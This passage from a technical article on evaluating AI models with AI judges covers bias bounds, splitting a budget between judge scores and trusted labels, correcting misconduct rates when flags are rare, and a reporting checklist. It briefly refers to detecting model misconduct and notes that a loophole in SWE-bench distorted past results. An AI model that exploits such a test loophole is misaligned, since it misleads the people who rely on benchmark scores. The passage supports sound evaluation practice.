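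Landesberg and Narayan derive another bound from the range of judge scores in the labelled data. If 4% of a new policy's responses have scores outside that range, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, those responses can shift the average by at most 0.04. They advise against reporting an absolute value when the share exceeds 5% and the correction is flat at the edges of the range. The bound covers only responses outside the range, but the correction can also be wrong inside it where labels are scarce, as with the buggy policy in their programming test.

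### Dividing the money between scores and labels

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many judge scores and how many trusted labels to buy. Suppose the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{m}$$

for $n$ judged responses and $m$ labels, which cost $c_s$ and $c_y$ each. One more judged response reduces the variance by about $\sigma_s^2/n^2$, or $\sigma_s^2/(c_s n^2)$ per unit of money. The figure for labels is $\sigma_c^2/(c_y m^2)$. If one were larger, the evaluator could gain by moving money to it, so at the best split they are equal:

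$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{c_s n^2} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{c_y m^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{m}{n} = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_y}}$$

The same equation gives a simple check. At the best split, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending.

Landesberg and Narayan apply this rule to their own Chatbot Arena test, with its cost ratio of about 16 to 1. With 1,000 judged responses and 50 labels, the labels took 44% of the money but accounted for about 90% of the variance, so there were too few of them. These figures imply that $\sigma_c^2/\sigma_s^2$ is $0.9 \times 50/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.45$, and the best ratio is

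$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{0.45} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{16}} = 0.17$$

For the same money, the evaluator could buy 489 scores and 82 labels. This would reduce the variance by 25% and the standard error by 13%. The exact split isn't critical, since labelling anywhere between 10% and 25% of the responses would give a variance within about 6% of the minimum.

Human experts usually cost far more than 16 times as much as an AI judge. If they cost 500 times as much and the variances stay the same, the best share of responses for experts to label falls to 3%, but those labels take 94% of the budget.

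If a single correction serves five policies, evaluators following the rule would label just under 38% as many responses as the judge scores for each policy, because each label improves all five estimates. But the rule accounts only for variance, not for the transport bias that sharing a correction can add, so separate labels for each policy may be worth the extra cost.

Evaluators who use the Rogan-Gladen correction for rare misconduct also have to choose how many harmless runs and how many runs with misconduct to label. In the example with 1% misconduct, an approximate rule from Lee and colleagues gives about 15 harmless runs for every run with misconduct, while minimising the variance directly gives about 46. The two differ because the rule uses the flag rate in place of the true rate, and most flags in this example are false. With either ratio, nearly all the labels should go to harmless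 runs, because the main uncertainty is how often the judge wrongly flags a harmless run.

### A short reporting list

Fiedler offers a checklist for evaluations with AI judges, which includes stating what randomness an interval represents and weakening the claim when the judge performs badly. NIST recommends sharing transcripts or, failing that, the test settings and the method used to review the runs. Together with the errors described above, these suggest that a report should give:

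- the exact model version, the population of prompts, the people whose judgement sets the standard, and the rule for settling their disagreements, because a different choice can reverse the result
- the number of separate scenarios, the runs of each, and how rewound or refused runs count, which exposes intervals that treat repeats as new evidence
- the judge's version and instructions, with its sensitivity and specificity for each policy and the number of labels behind them, so that readers can see whether false alarms could explain the result
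- how many flagged and unflagged runs people checked, since only the unflagged ones can reveal missed misconduct
- which policy's responses the trusted labels came from, which exposes a correction borrowed from another model
- whether anyone used the judge, or a similar one, to train or select the policy, and from how many candidates, which exposes the winner's curse
- the standard error, the bias bound and the bias at which the conclusion would change, as three separate numbers, which exposes a conclusion that holds only if the bias is zero
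- the transcripts, or at least a representative sample, which can expose errors that nobody thought to look for. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, a coding test whose public logs let outsiders check how far a loophole in the test had affected past results.
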